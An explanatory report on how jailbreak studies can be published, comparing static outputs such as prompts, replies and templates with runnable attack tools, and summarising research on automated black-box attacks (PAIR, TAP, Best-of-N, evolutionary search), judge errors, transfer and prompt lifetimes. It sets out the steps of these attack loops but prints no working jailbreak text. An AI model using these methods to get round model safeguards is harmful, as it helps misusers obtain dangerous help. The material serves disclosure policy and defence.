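# Publishing jailbreak research: static attack outputs versus runnable attack tools

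## What can be released when a jailbreak study is published?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something its safeguards exist to block. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the usual form as a wrapper, which is extra text that a user puts around a request the model would refuse so that the model answers it. The best-known early example, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, dates from the first release of ChatGPT and could be attached to almost any forbidden question.

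Researchers look for jailbreaks so that developers can fix them. Much of this search is now automated. A program sends the model a series of candidate prompts, adjusting them as it goes, until one works. At the end of the study, the team has prompts, replies, logs and code, and must decide how much to release publicly.

### What a jailbreak has to get past

Developers train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, and they also add classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of the company's Claude models, describes these as smaller AI systems that check both what users ask and what the model produces, and that can stop a response. A prompt may get past the model's training and still fail because a classifier flags the answer. In Anthropic's own tests on 10,000 jailbreak prompts, classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, as Kumari reports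 in *Explained*, a newspaper primer. They also block a fair number of harmless requests. Anthropic has said that every safeguard in the industry is open to jailbreaks of limited scope, and that somebody will probably find broader ones in time.

Someone attacking a commercial model normally has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see replies but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its internal scores. Here, "target model" means the model together with any filters around it. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, used known techniques to test eight models under black-box conditions for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 percent without a jailbreak to 18.65 percent with one, but results varied widely between models. Three of the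 larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than they gave to plain requests, perhaps because they refused anything that looked like a jailbreak or could not make sense of the disguised request. All eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Someone who has downloaded a model can also tamper with it directly as it runs, so a jailbreak is only one of several ways to attack it.

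Jailbreaks differ in reach. A narrow one unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, set the threshold for a universal jailbreak at 75 percent of a domain's test requests. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model or request it was not developed for, and their study shows how unevenly this can happen. The team, from the safety non-profit FAR.AI, ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models in the summer of 2026. Of these, 448 worked as universal jailbreaks on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None did on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The team left out attacks that adapt to the target, so the results do not show that those two models are unbreakable. By early August, Barton-Cooper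 and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, could cite a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

All of this work is dual-use, meaning that the same finding can help both attackers and defenders. A developer can turn records of successful attacks into tests that every later version of a model must pass. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, proposes this use for its own results. But someone who wants to misuse a model can paste the same text into a chat window.

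### What there is to release

Attack artifacts, meaning anything from a jailbreak study that others could reuse, run from a loose idea to a working service. In rough order, with what the reader needs before each does anything:

| Release | Skill | Money | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the idea | Inventing the wording and recognising a success | Little, apart from time | An account with the target model |
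| Pseudocode (a program's steps in outline) | Programming, and judgement to fill the gaps | Fees for many calls to the target | A programming interface (API) to the target |
| Single prompt | Copying and pasting | Almost none | A target still open to that prompt |
| Reusable template | Writing a request into the blank | Almost none | A target still open to that template |
| Transcript | Enough subject knowledge to use the reply | None for the reply | None for the reply |
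| Code | Installing and configuring software | Fees for the target and often for helper models | An API to the target |
| Trained attacker model | Running a model from its weights | Owned or rented hardware, plus fees for the target | The weights, and an API to the target |
| Hosted service | Filling in a form | Whatever the operator charges | The operator's permission |

A description of a jailbreak technique leaves the reader a lot to do. Crescendo, which Microsoft described in 2024, starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden subject. That description is easy to understand, but it contains no text that a reader could use as a prompt. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, but they seldom copied a prompt word for word, because developers patch exact texts that circulate widely. The techniques still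 worked when the team wrote new prompts for them. A prompt is therefore easier to use than a description but often stops working sooner, so the order of the table is not a ranking of danger.

Pseudocode is hard to place in that order. Fang, Zheng and colleagues observe in *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) that many jailbreak methods keep their logic in the wording of their prompts, so an outline without the wording may leave out most of the attack. Small changes to the wording or the sequence of steps can also change the result materially. A reader with a single prompt has the wording and needs only to retry it if it fails, because a model's replies vary and another try may work.

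A transcript records the whole exchange. An attack like Crescendo unfolds over several turns, so only a transcript shows all of it. People also post transcripts, or screenshots of them, as proof of a jailbreak, but they don't always convince others. When the hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Claude Fable 5's answers on sensitive topics, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post didn't show a jailbreak of its safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

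With attack code, attackers can substitute money for much of the skill they would otherwise need. FAR.AI's toolkit found universal jailbreaks by combining techniques at random, at an average cost of about $58 each on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues point out that these figures apply only to an attacker who already has the toolkit. Skill still helped: an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose 500 combinations by hand, and 385 of them worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random combinations.

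A trained attacker model is a language model taught to write jailbreaks, and its file contains some of a red-teamer's skill. A well-kept attack log can also preserve a little of that skill. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* describes MemoAttack, a system that builds up a memory of earlier attacks, and recommends handling those records as sensitive because they may contain reusable strategies.

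A hosted service requires less of its users than any other form of release, but the operator keeps control. The operator can vet users, log what they do, cap the number of queries and shut the service down, none of which is possible with a file that people have already downloaded.

### The prompt and the reply

A static output is a fixed product of a finished attack and does not adapt when the target changes. It can be either the prompt that broke the model or the harmful reply that the prompt obtained. These carry quite different risks and should not be conflated, though they often are. A prompt is useful to a misuser as long as it still works on some model they can access. A reply contains the harmful information itself, so readers can use it without a model, even after the model that produced it has been patched.

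Blocking a jailbreak technique does not remove the outputs it has already produced, as the case of Claude Fable 5 showed in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting the model so that it identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The findings and the exploit code already existed, and Anthropic addressed those separately by giving the same task to other models, several of them much weaker, all of which could produce the same demonstration. CNAS, writing before the government lifted the restrictions it had imposed on the model, called the severity of the episode contested.

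How dangerous a reply is depends on what people can already find elsewhere, which changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks illustrates this with a hypothetical about Log4Shell, a real software flaw from December 2021. In the hypothetical, no other tool could have found the flaw at that date, so a jailbroken model that revealed it would have helped an attacker greatly. A model that reveals it now adds nothing, since every scanner detects it. Instructions for making a chemical weapon will not go out of date that way. The draft also lets assessors raise a rating because of one severe output, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

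A published reply that was counted as a successful jailbreak may still be useless. Studies count successes with a judge, the program or model that decides whether a reply is a jailbreak. The judges that Timm and colleagues used scored whether a reply complied, stayed on the subject and contained the expected kinds of harmful detail, but not whether the detail was correct. The people who checked the judges' work were experts in red-teaming, not in chemistry or biology.

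A team can release prompts without the model's replies, or replies without the full prompts that produced them. FAR.AI's report prints two abridged replies, each below the harmful request, but leaves out the jailbreak. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) offers 1,554 prompts under access conditions and no harmful replies, because its compilers asked models only to label the prompts, not to answer them. A team can also publish or withhold the bare request, without the jailbreak. MemoAttack's developers list harmful goals, successful prompts and harmful replies separately, and withhold all of them.

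### Templates, and other text that works like a tool

A runnable tool is code that can search for new jailbreaks, along with any trained attacker model it needs. A template is static by that definition, because it is a text file with a blank for the request and doesn't adapt to the model's replies. It still does much of what a tool does, since a reader can fill in the blank and get a new jailbreak, possibly for a request the researchers never tried. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), describes a universal jailbreak fairly accurately as "a reusable key".

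A published prompt can serve as a template even if it has no blank for the request. If the prompt is universal, a reader can replace the researchers' request with another. Whether this works depends on how well the prompt transfers between requests. A team that prints one example for illustration may therefore release a template without intending to, and it can't tell without testing the prompt on other requests.

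A runnable tool can also produce static attacks. Timm and colleagues call an attack static if it doesn't respond to the target's behaviour, and dynamic if it queries the target repeatedly and adapts to the results. Every attack in their study is static, but a program assembled the random ones from 67 building blocks, which allow more than a hundred million valid combinations. The blocks alone are text. Together with a script that combines them and tries out the results, they form a tool that finds new jailbreaks, even though none of its prompts adapt to the target.

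A written description of an attack can also be almost as usable as code. Fang and colleagues built a system of AI agents that read jailbreak papers and write working attack programs from them. For 8 of their 30 attacks, the agents had only the paper's text.

A template stops working when a developer fixes the vulnerability it exploits, but someone with a search program can run it again to look for another. A team that wants to publish without helping misusers can therefore print the prompts and withhold the program. Maple and colleagues did not think that was cautious enough for their benchmark, and withheld the prompts and templates along with the code. Other researchers would say that withholding even the program alone hurts defenders, who need to run attacks to test against them. The choice depends on whether publishing only static outputs leaves misusers with less than they would have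 if the tool were released too, given what they can already do without either, and whether that benefit justifies the loss to defenders.

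## How does an automated attack find a jailbreak from a model's replies alone?

A program with black-box access can't see why a model refused, but it can search for a jailbreak using only the replies. It sends a candidate prompt to the target model and passes the reply to a judge, which scores how fully the reply meets the harmful request. If the score is high enough, the program saves the prompt and stops. Otherwise, it keeps or revises the candidate and tries again until it reaches its query budget, the maximum number of calls it may make to the target.

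In mathematical terms this is a search. Write x for the harmful request and y₁, y₂, … for the target's replies to the successive prompts. A judge J gives each reply a 1 if it fulfils x and a 0 if it doesn't (some judges also give scores in between). The program looks for the prompt with the highest judge score that it can find within B calls, so it succeeds on x if

max { J(x, y₁), J(x, y₂), …, J(x, y_B) } = 1.

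The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which this happens. The formula does not specify how the program gets from one prompt to the next, and the methods differ in this step.

### PAIR

Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, built an early version of the loop and named it Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, or PAIR. They took the idea from social engineering, the art of talking people into breaking rules, and gave the talking to a second language model, the attacker. PAIR has four steps:

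1. The attacker model receives the harmful request and a description of its task, and writes a candidate prompt.
2. The program sends that prompt to the target, which replies.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether they amount to a jailbreak.
4. If they don't, the program hands the prompt, the reply and the score back to the attacker model, which writes a new prompt.

The attacker model keeps the full history of its attempts, so by the fifth it has four refusals to work from. With each new prompt, it also writes an assessment of its progress. The target receives each prompt in a new chat that contains none of the earlier attempts. The attack needs no special access to either model, and a team can replace either one with another model.

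Chao and colleagues allowed PAIR at most 90 calls per request. It succeeded on 88 percent of their test requests against Vicuna, a small open-weight model, 73 percent against Gemini Pro, 48 percent against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2. All of these models are long out of date. The number of calls mattered more at the time than the success rates. A success on GPT-4 took about 24 calls on average, while the attack they compared PAIR with used around 256,000 calls per request and needed the model's weights.

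### Trees, random variation and evolution

PAIR follows one line of revisions at a time (a team can run several side by side), so a line that starts badly may waste all its calls. Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, introduced Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), in which the attacker model writes several variants of a prompt at each step. Another model discards the variants that look unlikely to work before they reach the target. After the target answers the rest, the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts and branches again from those.

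On GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90 percent of requests with about 29 calls each, while the best earlier method succeeded on 60 percent with about 38. Mehrotra and colleagues also removed each part of TAP in turn to measure its effect. Without branching, success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84 to 48 percent. Without pruning, the success rate stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many calls.

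*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses no attacker model. A program makes random surface changes to a request, sends each version to the target and stops at the first harmful reply. It doesn't use refusals to guide later changes. The attack relies on the randomness in a model's replies and on the model's sensitivity to trivial differences in its input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 percent of requests when each was sent once in its plain form, 41 percent within 100 variations and 78 percent within 10,000.

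Evolutionary search scores a population of prompts, keeps the best, and recombines or randomly alters them to produce the next generation. Rainbow Teaming, one such method, also keeps an archive with places for different kinds of attack, which helps prevent the population from turning into copies of one trick. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that another, GPTFuzzer, has to start from jailbreaks that already work. A published collection of prompts can therefore give a search program its starting point.

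Each team tested its own method with its own choice of models, judge and budget, so these rates are weak evidence of which method is best. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to a medical trial that compares the three-year survival rate under one treatment with the two-year rate under another. A larger sample would not make the trial's comparison valid.

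### Equal budgets

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, reran 11 published methods, allowing each the same number of calls to the target model. They counted every reply the target generated, including refusals, blocked replies and replies used during a method's warm-up, and they stopped working on a request after the first success. They counted calls instead of computing power because every black-box attack has to call the target, and providers limit calls and may suspend accounts that send many harmful requests. An outsider can also count calls exactly, but can only guess how much computation a closed model performs.

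The main test allowed up to 100 calls for each of 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The targets were two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, and GPT-4o. In a smaller test, He and colleagues tried four of the methods on newer commercial models, with 20 calls for each of 100 requests. The table gives success rates for the methods described above, another evolutionary method called AutoDAN, and the two strongest of the remaining methods.

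| Method | How it searches | Up to 100 calls, average of five models | Up to 20 calls, GPT-5 | Up to 20 calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Up to 20 calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | An attacker model rewrites the request and sets it in a scenario | 98.7% | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| CodeAttack | Tries eight fixed templates, then stops | 90.7% | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | Random variation | 81.3% | 7% | 2% | 12% |
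| TAP | Tree with pruning | 70.3% | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| Rainbow Teaming | Evolutionary, with an archive | 65.9% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| PAIR | Single line of revisions | 60.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPTFuzzer | Evolutionary, from known jailbreaks | 43.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| AutoDAN | Evolutionary | 27.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

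The two tests used different requests and different judges, and the judge in the smaller test was strict, so a drop from the third column to the fourth isn't due only to harder targets or fewer calls. The averages also combine very different results for different target models. Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 98 percent of requests against the larger Llama model and on none against one of the gpt-oss models.

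Which attack does better depends on the number of calls. On the smaller Llama model, TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5 percent to 43.5 percent after five calls, but Best-of-N led by 96.0 percent to 91.5 percent after 100. TAP gets more out of its first few calls because it filters its prompts and learns from the replies, while Best-of-N's random variation keeps gaining with more calls. An attacker who expects to lose the account quickly would prefer TAP, but one with a downloaded model and plenty of time might not bother with it.

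In the main test, eight hand-written templates beat PAIR, TAP and all the evolutionary methods, even though those methods are more sophisticated. The templates did much worse on the newer models. CodeAttack's templates, which date from 2024, succeeded on 11 percent of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TAP, an older method that writes new prompts each time, succeeded on 43 percent. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two methods performed almost equally well. Developers may have trained their models against well-known templates, although He and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and TAP was also allowed more calls. The results on GPT-5 and Claude nevertheless suggest that a search method can stay effective longer than fixed templates from the same period.

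Methods that make the same number of calls to the target can differ in total computation. In the smaller test, TAP made about 50 calls per request to its attacker model and ReNeLLM about 19, while Best-of-N made none. Every method that needed an attacker model used the same small open-weight one, so a better-equipped attacker might do better than the table shows. On the other hand, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are older than the OpenAI and Anthropic models on which FAR.AI's static attacks produced no universal jailbreak.

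### How much a refusal gives away

PAIR and TAP use an attacker model to improve their prompts based on the target's replies. A written refusal often shows why the target refused, and sometimes contains part of an answer, which the attacker model can use to revise the prompt, whereas a reply of just "blocked" shows only that the attempt failed.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, worked out what this information is worth. They measure how much a single reply reveals about the thing the attacker wants to know, such as whether an attack will succeed, and express it as I, a number of bits. To bring the chance of failure down to ε, an attacker then needs at least

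log₂(1/ε) / I

calls. Take an attacker who will accept a 1 percent chance of failure. The top of the fraction is log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits. If each reply leaks a tenth of a bit, the attacker needs at least 67 calls, and if it leaks a hundredth of a bit, at least 665. Halving the leak doubles the minimum.

Their experiments on seven models followed this pattern closely. When attackers saw only the text of the answer, they needed about a thousand queries. Adding the model's internal scores for each word cut this to about a hundred, and adding the model's written reasoning cut it to a few dozen. (PAIR's average of 24 calls isn't comparable, because it leaves out the requests on which PAIR failed.) Attacks that paraphrased the request without using earlier replies needed far more queries, and extra information didn't help them.

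Kaneko and Baldwin didn't test a target that reveals only whether an attempt was blocked, but their formula suggests that attacking one would take many queries. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one bit, and almost nothing if nearly every attempt is blocked. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an attack from the UK's AI Security Institute that uses only this signal, took about 660,000 queries against one company's filter and 800,000 against another's.

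Uniform refusals may have a similar effect. He et al. also tested AutoDAN-Turbo, which chooses its next strategy based on the target's last reply. It succeeded on about 90 percent of requests against the Llama models but on only 38.5 and 16 percent against the two gpt-oss models. They suggest that gpt-oss words its refusals so uniformly that the program learns little from them. Best-of-N, which ignores the wording of refusals, reached 92 and 71 percent on the same two models. Developers can therefore slow attacks that learn from replies by making refusals less informative, but this doesn't slow attacks that only sample. It also leaves honest users without an explanation when the model refuses their requests by mistake.

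### Many tries at low odds

Best-of-N can succeed even when each try is unlikely to work, because it makes many tries. Suppose each try succeeds with probability 0.02, independently of the others. The chance that 20 tries all fail is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent, so the chance of at least one success is about 33 percent. With 100 tries, that chance rises to 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. In general, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries, each with probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

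In PAIR or TAP, each prompt builds on the previous ones, so the chance of success changes during the run. It rises if the attacker model's prompts are improving and stays low if the model keeps reusing an approach that doesn't work.

Requests also differ in difficulty, so the average success rate on a single try is a poor guide to what an attacker will achieve with many tries. If every request has a 2 percent chance of succeeding per try, the attack will have succeeded on about 87 percent of them after 100 tries each. If half the requests have a 4 percent chance and the other half never succeed, the average is still 2 percent, but the attack will have succeeded on only about 49 percent, and more tries can't take it past 50. Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of spread when they estimated the success probability of 100 harmful prompts separately. As they raised the randomness of the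 model's replies, the average hardly moved until the highest settings, but the differences between prompts grew a great deal.

*Depth, Not Breadth (2026)* points out that repeated tries help only if they differ from one another. If neither the prompt nor the target varies, the hundredth reply will be the same as the first. Hughes and colleagues compared varying the prompt with repeating the same request, and after 500 tries the varied prompts had succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often, depending on the model.

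Hughes and colleagues also found that success rates rose with the number of tries along a fairly regular curve, close to a power law. For text, they could use the first 1,000 tries to predict the success rate after 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average. *Escaping Alignment (2026)* disputes that the curve is a clean power law. It also notes that averaging over prompts with different chances of success is known to produce curves of about this shape, so the regularity may come largely from the mix of easy and hard requests.

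A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open-weight model, without any jailbreak. A language-model judge found no successes when they sent each request once, but found at least one success for half of the requests when they sent each one 100 times. A cruder judge, which counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, put the figure at 100 percent. One of the researchers read the replies and put it at roughly 42 percent.

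### When the judge is wrong

That gap between 42 and 100 percent comes from the judge alone. Nguyen and colleagues found a wider gap when they tested attacks that translate the request into a language with little training data. These attacks had a success rate of 96.0 percent under the phrase-matching judge, the highest of the eight methods in the study, but 2.7 percent, the lowest, under the language-model judge, which required a specific and convincing answer. The team read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 were the request itself translated back into English, with neither a refusal nor any help.

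False positives build up over repeated tries just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors are independent, an attack that makes 100 tries per request will appear to succeed on 63 percent of requests against a model that never gives a harmful reply. This is why Hughes and colleagues read every reply their judge flagged. Teams that skip this step tend to overrate whichever method makes the most tries.

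*A Coin Flip for Safety (2026)* tested four widely used automated judges on 6,642 replies labelled by people and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. False positives made up an especially large part of Best-of-N's apparent success. The sample was hard because it contained only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, and the four judges would do better on a sample that included plain refusals. But an attack's success rate depends on how these doubtful replies are judged. The study recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of replies it marks as harmful that really are. With a precision of one half, a reported rate of 80 percent becomes 40 percent.

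Judges also miss real jailbreaks. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge? (2026)* tested judges on 596 replies labelled by people. Three general chat models caught between 6 and 65 percent of the harmful replies. A classifier trained for the job caught 97 percent, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Chao and colleagues faced the same trade-off in choosing a judge for PAIR. GPT-4 missed 7 percent of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 16 percent of harmless replies. The judge they picked wrongly flagged only 7 percent but missed 47 percent of jailbreaks, so PAIR's original success rates may well have been too low.

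The judge scores replies, decides when the program stops and, in many methods, selects which prompts the program develops further. A program that searches for a high score may find harmless replies that the judge wrongly scores highly. Nguyen and colleagues advise using one judge to guide the search and a different one for the final count. Even then, a reply counted as a success may not be useful to anyone. The people who labelled replies for *A Coin Flip for Safety*, like FAR.AI's judges, checked whether the model complied, not whether its instructions would work.

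### After the run

At the end of a run, the team has a few successful prompts with their replies, many more failed ones, and the attack program. When PAIR succeeded against GPT-4, it had typically tried about 23 other prompts that failed. When it never succeeded on a request, it left up to 90 failed prompts. With Best-of-N, the failures for a difficult request can number in the thousands.

The successful prompts do not work reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent theirs to the model again, the prompts produced a harmful reply only about 20 percent of the time. The program had stopped at the first reply that counted as harmful, and often that reply was due more to chance than to the prompt. The failed attempts show what the target refused and, in PAIR's case, how the attacker model responded to each refusal. The program contains none of these results, but it can produce new ones by making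 another set of calls.

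## What can a misuser do with published prompts, and what does a runnable tool add?

Once a working jailbreak prompt is published, a reader can copy it, add a request if there is a blank for one, and paste it into a chat window. A search program takes more effort because its user has to install it, connect it to a model and pay for the model calls. But the same user can run it again after the developer has blocked the first prompt it found. More people can therefore use a prompt, but a program keeps working for longer. Comparing the two means roughly estimating both differences, then subtracting what the same people could have done anyway.

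### Almost anyone can use a prompt

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes an automated attack whose developers plan to release the code and trained models to everyone but withhold the collected prompts, because using the prompts "requires no technical skill or compute". This is the opposite of publishing only static outputs, and it makes sense if the main worry is how many people can act on a release.

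*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models. When measuring how long each attack takes to run, it counted hand-written prompts as taking no time.

A published prompt doesn't work every time, so a misuser may still need to send it more than once. Hughes and colleagues' prompts succeeded 20 percent of the time when they were sent again. At that rate, five independent attempts would give a 67 percent chance of at least one success and take a few minutes of pasting.

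### Where a published prompt works

A prompt that jailbreaks one model may not work on another. Chu and colleagues took prompts that nine attacks had generated against Vicuna, a small open-weight model, and tried them on eight other models. The prompts succeeded on an average of 44 percent of the test questions, compared with 40 percent for the same questions asked without a jailbreak.

The four-point average covers 160 questions on 16 kinds of forbidden content, including some that the models answered willingly. They complied with 86 percent of plain questions about political campaigning, for instance. The borrowed prompts made more difference on subjects that the models usually refused. Success rose from 3 to 26 percent for illegal activities, from 10 to 27 percent for malicious software and from 8 to 19 percent for terrorist content. A misuser with someone else's prompt would still have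 failed most of the time on these subjects, but less often than with a plain request.

Transfer also depended on how the attack made the prompt. LAA, an attack that starts from a hand-written template and adjusts it by random search, produced prompts that succeeded on 63 percent of questions across the eight other models and on 99 percent against GPT-3.5. PAIR's prompts succeeded on 40 percent, no better than plain questions. PAIR writes each prompt for a particular request and model, so it isn't surprising that its prompts transfer poorly. A template that works on many requests also seems to transfer better between models.

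Success depended as much on the model as on the prompt. One of the three most upvoted prompts on a jailbreak-sharing site worked on 99 percent of questions with GPT-3.5 and on all of them with DeepSeek-V3, but on none with Llama 3. On the Llama models overall, reused jailbreaks succeeded less often than plain questions. Chu and colleagues suspect that these models react to the look of a jailbreak as well as to the harmful request inside it.

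Public prompts had equally uneven results in a small test from 2026. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports on 73 jailbreak prompts, mostly from Reddit, Discord, code repositories and research papers, tried on six models. Three of these were very small open-weight models. Excluding runs that timed out, 49 of 53 prompts succeeded on Google's Gemma 3, 36 of 52 on Meta's Llama 3.2 and 8 of 55 on Alibaba's Qwen3. About a quarter of the runs on these three timed out, so the true rates could be rather different, and models this small would be little help to a misuser. Even so, a prompt that has been on Reddit for a while may still work.

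### How long published prompts last

Chu and colleagues also tested 12 black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January to August 2024. In mid-February, OpenAI switched GPT-3.5 to a newer version, and every attack except PAIR became less effective. Hand-written prompts and most attacks that disguise the request became largely ineffective. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer worked fairly consistently through the updates, presumably because they are search programs that can write new prompts each time they run.

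GPT-4 stayed on the same version for the whole period, and only two of the attacks weakened on it, both slightly. A public prompt could therefore keep working for months on a model that nobody updated, then fail the day a new version arrived. Both models are now long out of date, but the results suggest that a prompt's lifetime depends more on what the developer does than on how old the prompt is.

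Developers can now add a classifier to stop a prompt, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, instead of replacing the model. Even a small classifier can block a whole family of prompts. Chu and colleagues tested eight published defences, including Prompt Guard, a lightweight classifier from Meta. It cut the success rate of LAA, the strongest attack in their study, from 87 percent to zero. It cut PAIR's success rate only from 64 to 56 percent and TAP's from 65 to 59.

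With all eight defences running together, the success rate of every attack that starts from known jailbreaks fell to zero or close to it, while PAIR still succeeded on 16 percent of questions and TAP on 19 percent. Prompts derived from a few well-known jailbreaks resemble each other, so a classifier can learn to spot them. In this test, variety protected an attack more than searching did. DrAttack, which rewords each request with harmless-looking synonyms, kept the highest success rate, at 36 percent.

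More recent tests compare models instead of dates, so they don't give a prompt's lifetime in days, but they suggest a similar decline. *JailMeter* (2026) reports a retest of 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, in which success generally fell from older models to newer ones, most clearly within a single family. Larger models, however, can be more susceptible to elaborate prompts because they are better at carrying them out. In He and colleagues' tests, the eight templates from 2024 that did so well on older models succeeded on only 11 percent of requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6.

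None of this applies to a model that people have already downloaded. Its developer can't patch those copies, so a prompt that works on one today will work on it indefinitely.

### FAR.AI's test of public techniques

The idea behind a prompt can still work after the prompt itself stops working. The test that FAR.AI published in July 2026 is good evidence of this. Timm and colleagues used 67 static techniques, nearly all adapted from public sources. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, anyone with a search engine could find the building blocks of some of the successful attacks in about fifteen minutes.

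The team's software then combined these techniques into 1,000 attacks. Each attack used one of 23 techniques to carry the harmful request, plus a random selection of others, such as disguising the text or sending a fixed follow-up message. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations by hand, also spread evenly over the 23 techniques.

The team tested all 1,500 attacks on each model in three rounds. The first round used eight harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. An attack that worked on at least half of a domain's requests was then tried on 24 new requests in that domain. If it worked on at least half of those too, the team ran it on the domain's full set of 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75 percent of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak.

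| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 448 | 249 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of each one found by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Estimated cost of a first one, chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
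| Estimated cost of a first one, cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Estimated cost of a first one, biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The $58 and $278 prices are averages, calculated by dividing what the team spent on random search by the number of jailbreaks it found. FAR.AI's announcement also gives a price of $24 for the cyber domain alone on Grok 4.5. But a misuser needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 448 share the same techniques, so they are not 448 separate weaknesses.

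Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding a first universal jailbreak in a given domain, allowing for the near-copies. They assumed an attacker who quickly tries each combination on eight requests and tests only the promising ones thoroughly. In the domains where the search found anything, an attacker who skipped the quick trial would pay far more, between $719 and $954 on Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

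The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, since nobody found a jailbreak at that price. When 1,000 random attempts all fail, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three in a thousand would succeed in the long run, so finding one by the same method would cost at least $14,200. The bound doesn't apply to other methods, and someone found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks.

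Random search found no universal biological jailbreak on any of the four models, but some of these failures may be due to errors by the automated judges. When the team checked the judges against human labels, it found that they had missed a third of the real biological jailbreaks. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that always worked would score about 67 percent, below the 75 percent threshold. The misses probably aren't spread that evenly, because the same system found ten universal biological jailbreaks among the expert-guided attacks on the older Grok 4.3.

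### Old material, and software that combines it

Attack techniques that have long been public still work on models whose developers haven't defended against them. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them, as did their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Timm and colleagues attribute this to more than a year of work on layered defences at both companies. FAR.AI adds in its announcement that every weakness the team found belongs to a known class of attack with a known defence.

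A new model version doesn't by itself stop old techniques from working. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the expert-guided biological jailbreaks disappeared, but the number of universal jailbreaks in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Some developers may not patch published static outputs soon, though people who favour publishing them often assume they will.

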